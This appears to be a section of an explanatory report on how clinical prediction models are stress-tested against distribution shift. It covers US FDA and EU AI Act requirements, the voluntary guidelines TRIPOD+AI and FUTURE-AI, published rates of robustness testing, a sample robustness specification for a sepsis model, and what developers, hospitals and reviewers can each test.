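Four of the models earned their only other points for "interpretability", where the checklist rewarded a failure. Each model produced a set of possible answers for each patient (disease, no disease, or both) that should have included the right one 90% of the time. A model got the points if it usually gave a single answer. The logistic regression gave one for all 97 patients but was right for only 24%, the same share it would get by calling everyone diseased. The study warns that single answers mean little without checking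 how often they are right.

The data may also have been corrupted or mismatched when they moved between the two sources. The study used creatinine to decide which Boston patients had kidney disease, and creatinine was also one of the models' inputs. Even a crude ranking by creatinine should have identified most of the cases, yet the models ranked patients little better than chance. A different mix of patients is unlikely to explain that by itself. A hospital that saw this result should check the inputs before concluding that the model is at fault.

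The study fixed its limits before the analysis, which is good practice, but it drew them from reporting standards and did no formal sample size calculations. Because it tested only models that failed badly, it also can't show whether a useful model would score well on the checklist. The older ovarian cancer score had a pooled AUROC of exactly 0.85, which meets the study's limit and would get full points for discrimination, although the score had only a 15% chance of being useful in a new centre.

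## Who requires stress tests, and how often are they done?

As of the end of 2026, no general rule in the United States or the European Union requires developers to test clinical models under specific distribution shifts. The closest US equivalent is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft in which the Food and Drug Administration recommends such testing for some medical devices. The EU's AI Act is binding, but Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness, does not yet apply to medical devices. Researchers can also follow two voluntary guidelines, TRIPOD+AI (2024) for reporting prediction models and FUTURE-AI (2025) for building and testing medical AI.

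| Document | Force | Testing under shifts | External validation | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft | Advice, not yet final | Yes, for foreseeable changes that carry enough risk | Yes | Yes, but often optional |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on many AI medical devices from August 2028 | Robustness required, no shifts named | Not mentioned | Required by another article |
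| TRIPOD+AI | Advice on writing papers | No | Only how to report it | No |
| FUTURE-AI | Advice | Yes, for variations the developer identifies | Yes | Yes |

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA published its draft guidance in January 2025 and explains in it that "should" means a recommendation, not a requirement. Manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the law. The final version was on the agency's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

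The advice closest to a stress test is that manufacturers should assess how robust a model is to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as far as the risk justifies it. A new scanner or a different policy on test orders would presumably count. But the manufacturer chooses which changes to test, how large to make them and how to estimate their effect. One manufacturer might only brighten its images slightly, while another might search for the pattern of test orders that most reduces the model's performance.

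For external validation, the FDA says test data should generally come from sites that did not supply the development data, and that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Even with three sites, the model would have a 25% chance of doing worse at a similar fourth hospital than at any of those three. The FDA also says manufacturers that use foreign data should explain how the patients, prevalence and medical practice compare with those in the US.

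Several other recommendations address problems that real models have had. Manufacturers should process test data as the device will process data in use, because a change of file format was enough to disable the Toronto kidney model. They should also describe any differences between the tested and released versions, set the criteria for success before the study, and report results by clinical site and by equipment, such as the brand of camera. However, a subgroup needs enough patients for a firm statistical conclusion only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it, so a result for a new camera could rest on very few patients.

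Whether the FDA requires a monitoring plan depends largely on how a device reaches the market. It generally doesn't require one for the many devices that use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It may require one for a new type of device, or as a condition of approving a high-risk device.

Whatever the route, manufacturers must have a system for managing risks and must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. These reports are a poor way to detect distribution shift. If a sepsis model starts to miss more cases after a change in test ordering, staff see a patient get worse but may not suspect the software.

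### Planned updates and exempt software

A second guidance document, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is also only advice, but it is final. Its current version dates from August 2025. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes how a manufacturer will modify its device and assess each modification. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

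The guidance therefore covers tests of updates, not a stress test of the original model. But a plan would be a good place for a manufacturer to commit to stress testing the model, repeating the same tests after every retraining, and withholding any version that fails.

Some clinical models need no FDA authorisation. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that final guidance from January 2026 still excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. HTI-1, a US regulation, covers predictive models in health record software. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) says that HTI-1 mainly requires disclosure and has no detailed requirements for robustness.

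### What EU law will require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those in the environment where people use them. Article 9 requires developers to test a system before they sell it, using metrics and thresholds set in advance.

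The duty to test is binding, but neither article specifies which shifts to test for or how much performance may fall. Technical standards could supply those details, but they are late, which is one reason EU legislators postponed the rules in a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus. The new date for medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* specifies that this date applies to devices that are AI systems, or use one as a safety component, and that need certification by an outside body.

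Older models may be exempt for much longer. According to The Legal 500, a system already on the market on that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. A private hospital could still be using a sepsis model in 2035 that never had to meet Article 15. How long a model stays exempt will depend largely on whether retraining or local tuning counts as a significant change. If it does, some manufacturers may choose not to update ageing models.

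Two further decisions could change what manufacturers have to do. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act needn't apply. A December 2025 proposal would also amend the device law. Mondaq reports that it would move some software into lower risk classes and let manufacturers rely more on non-clinical evidence, including computer-based studies. That might make simulated stress tests more useful, but any software that no longer needed outside certification would also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for devices.

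### Guidelines for researchers

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for papers about prediction models. Researchers who follow it should describe how the development and evaluation data differ in setting, patients, predictors and outcomes. If they examined whether performance differed between hospitals, they should also report the results. A paper that reports only a held-out test can still comply if it describes that test properly.

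FUTURE-AI, a voluntary guideline from an international panel of experts, makes the clearest call for stress tests of the four documents. It recommends that developers identify the variations that will occur in practice, such as differences in equipment, and test the model against them. It also recommends evaluating the model on external data and at the hospital that will use it.

### How often developers report such tests

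Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They recorded what evidence of robustness accompanied each one:

| Evidence | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Consistent performance on several datasets | 33.3% |
| No robustness test | 31.4% |
| Test on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Test on shifted data | 5.9% |
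| Test on synthetic data | 3.9% |

A model could have more than one kind of test. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 51 models, which would mean only three were tested on shifted data.

The most common evidence, consistent performance on several datasets, is also hard to interpret because, as Xian and colleagues point out, the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown. A model could perform equally well on two datasets from similar hospitals with the same scanners without being tested on any shift that matters.

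These figures don't show how often developers stress test ordinary risk scores. The sample includes language models and models that combine images with text, and developers may have run tests they never published. But a hospital can't use an unpublished test, so the low rate of published testing is still a problem for buyers.

### A written specification

Xian and colleagues propose basing each test on a robustness specification, a written list of the conditions most likely to cause problems for a particular task. To write one, a developer has to consider how a shift would damage the model and which performance measure needs protection.

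One example is a tool that drafts reports on MRI scans. Its specification covers scanners from the four leading vendors, differences in contrast and resolution, common imaging faults, and images that aren't MRI scans. The tool may reject a scan if the quality is too low. This is sensible, but a tester should count the rejections, because a tool that rejects a third of the scans from an old machine is of little use to a hospital that uses that machine.

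Many machine-learning tests search for a damaging change within a given mathematical distance of the original input, such as a maximum number of altered letters. Xian and colleagues prefer realistic changes, such as misspelled medical terms, because a mathematically small change may never occur in practice. Thams and colleagues objected to worst-case subsamples for much the same reason.

The example specifications are still too vague to settle an argument between a developer and a buyer. They don't say how severe an imaging fault should be or how much performance may fall. A more exact entry for a sepsis model might look like this, with the testing rates taken from the two-hospital study and the limits invented:

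| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and setting | Sepsis alerts in adult emergency departments |
| Shift | Doctors order lactate for 23% of patients instead of 11%, while age, sex and sepsis status stay the same |
| Measures | Sensitivity and number of alerts at the threshold in use |
| Limits | Sensitivity of at least 75%, and at most 12 alerts per 100 patients |
| Response to a failure | A warning to hospitals that test widely, or a repair and another test |

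An entry like this would also turn the FDA's "foreseeable changes" into something a reviewer could check.

Generative AI can receive almost any input, so even a long specification will leave gaps. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a paper in which the FDA acknowledges this and considers assessing such devices somewhat as clinicians are assessed. Developers would first use benchmarks to test knowledge, safety and generalisability, then confirm performance in realistic conditions, possibly through a silent trial. The FDA paper is a request for comments, so it creates no duties.

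### What hospitals check

In *Health Affairs* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had checked for bias. So roughly 40% of all hospitals used a model and had tested its accuracy locally.

The share of hospitals that run stress tests is probably far lower, because a hospital could answer yes after calculating one AUROC on last year's patients. That is external validation, which doesn't test the effect of future changes. Hospitals with high operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to evaluate locally. The hospitals least able to detect a bad model may therefore be the ones that use a supplier's model without evaluating it themselves.

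Monitoring after release doesn't obviously make up for this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they describe existing checks as often manual and sporadic.

### Who can run which test

No single party has everything needed for every test. The developer has the model and the training data but may know little about the next hospital to use the model. The hospital has its own patients' data but often can't retrain a commercial model, or even run it on altered inputs. A reviewer, such as a regulator or an insurer, may have only a file of predictions and outcomes.

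| Test | What it requires | Who can usually run it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prevalence | Predictions and outcomes | Developer, hospital or reviewer |
| Reweighting, worst-case loss or stability | Predictions, outcomes and the characteristics that may shift | Developer or hospital, or a reviewer with a few extra columns |
| Reweighting to match a particular hospital | The same data, plus the characteristics of that hospital's patients | Developer and hospital together |
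| Altered inputs or simulated images | A working copy of the model | Developer, or a hospital with test access |
| Comparison of several random seeds | Training data and code | Developer |
| Silent trial | A working model and live data | Hospital, usually with the supplier's help |

Xian and colleagues divide the work on foundation models in a similar way. Developers use robustness tests to choose a design and a training method, which takes a lot of resources. Users need few resources to test different wordings of their instructions to the model, and a moderate amount to learn which tasks to trust it with.

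The option in the second row of the table gives reviewers the most information for the least disclosure. A developer could supply one line per test patient with the prediction, the outcome, and perhaps age, sex, site and the tests ordered, without revealing its model. The reviewer could then choose the shifts, which helps because a developer who chooses them can pick ones under which its model still performs well.

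Sharing patients' records would still require privacy safeguards, even with so few columns. The file also couldn't show how the model would perform with a new scanner or a faulty sensor, because testing that requires running the model again.
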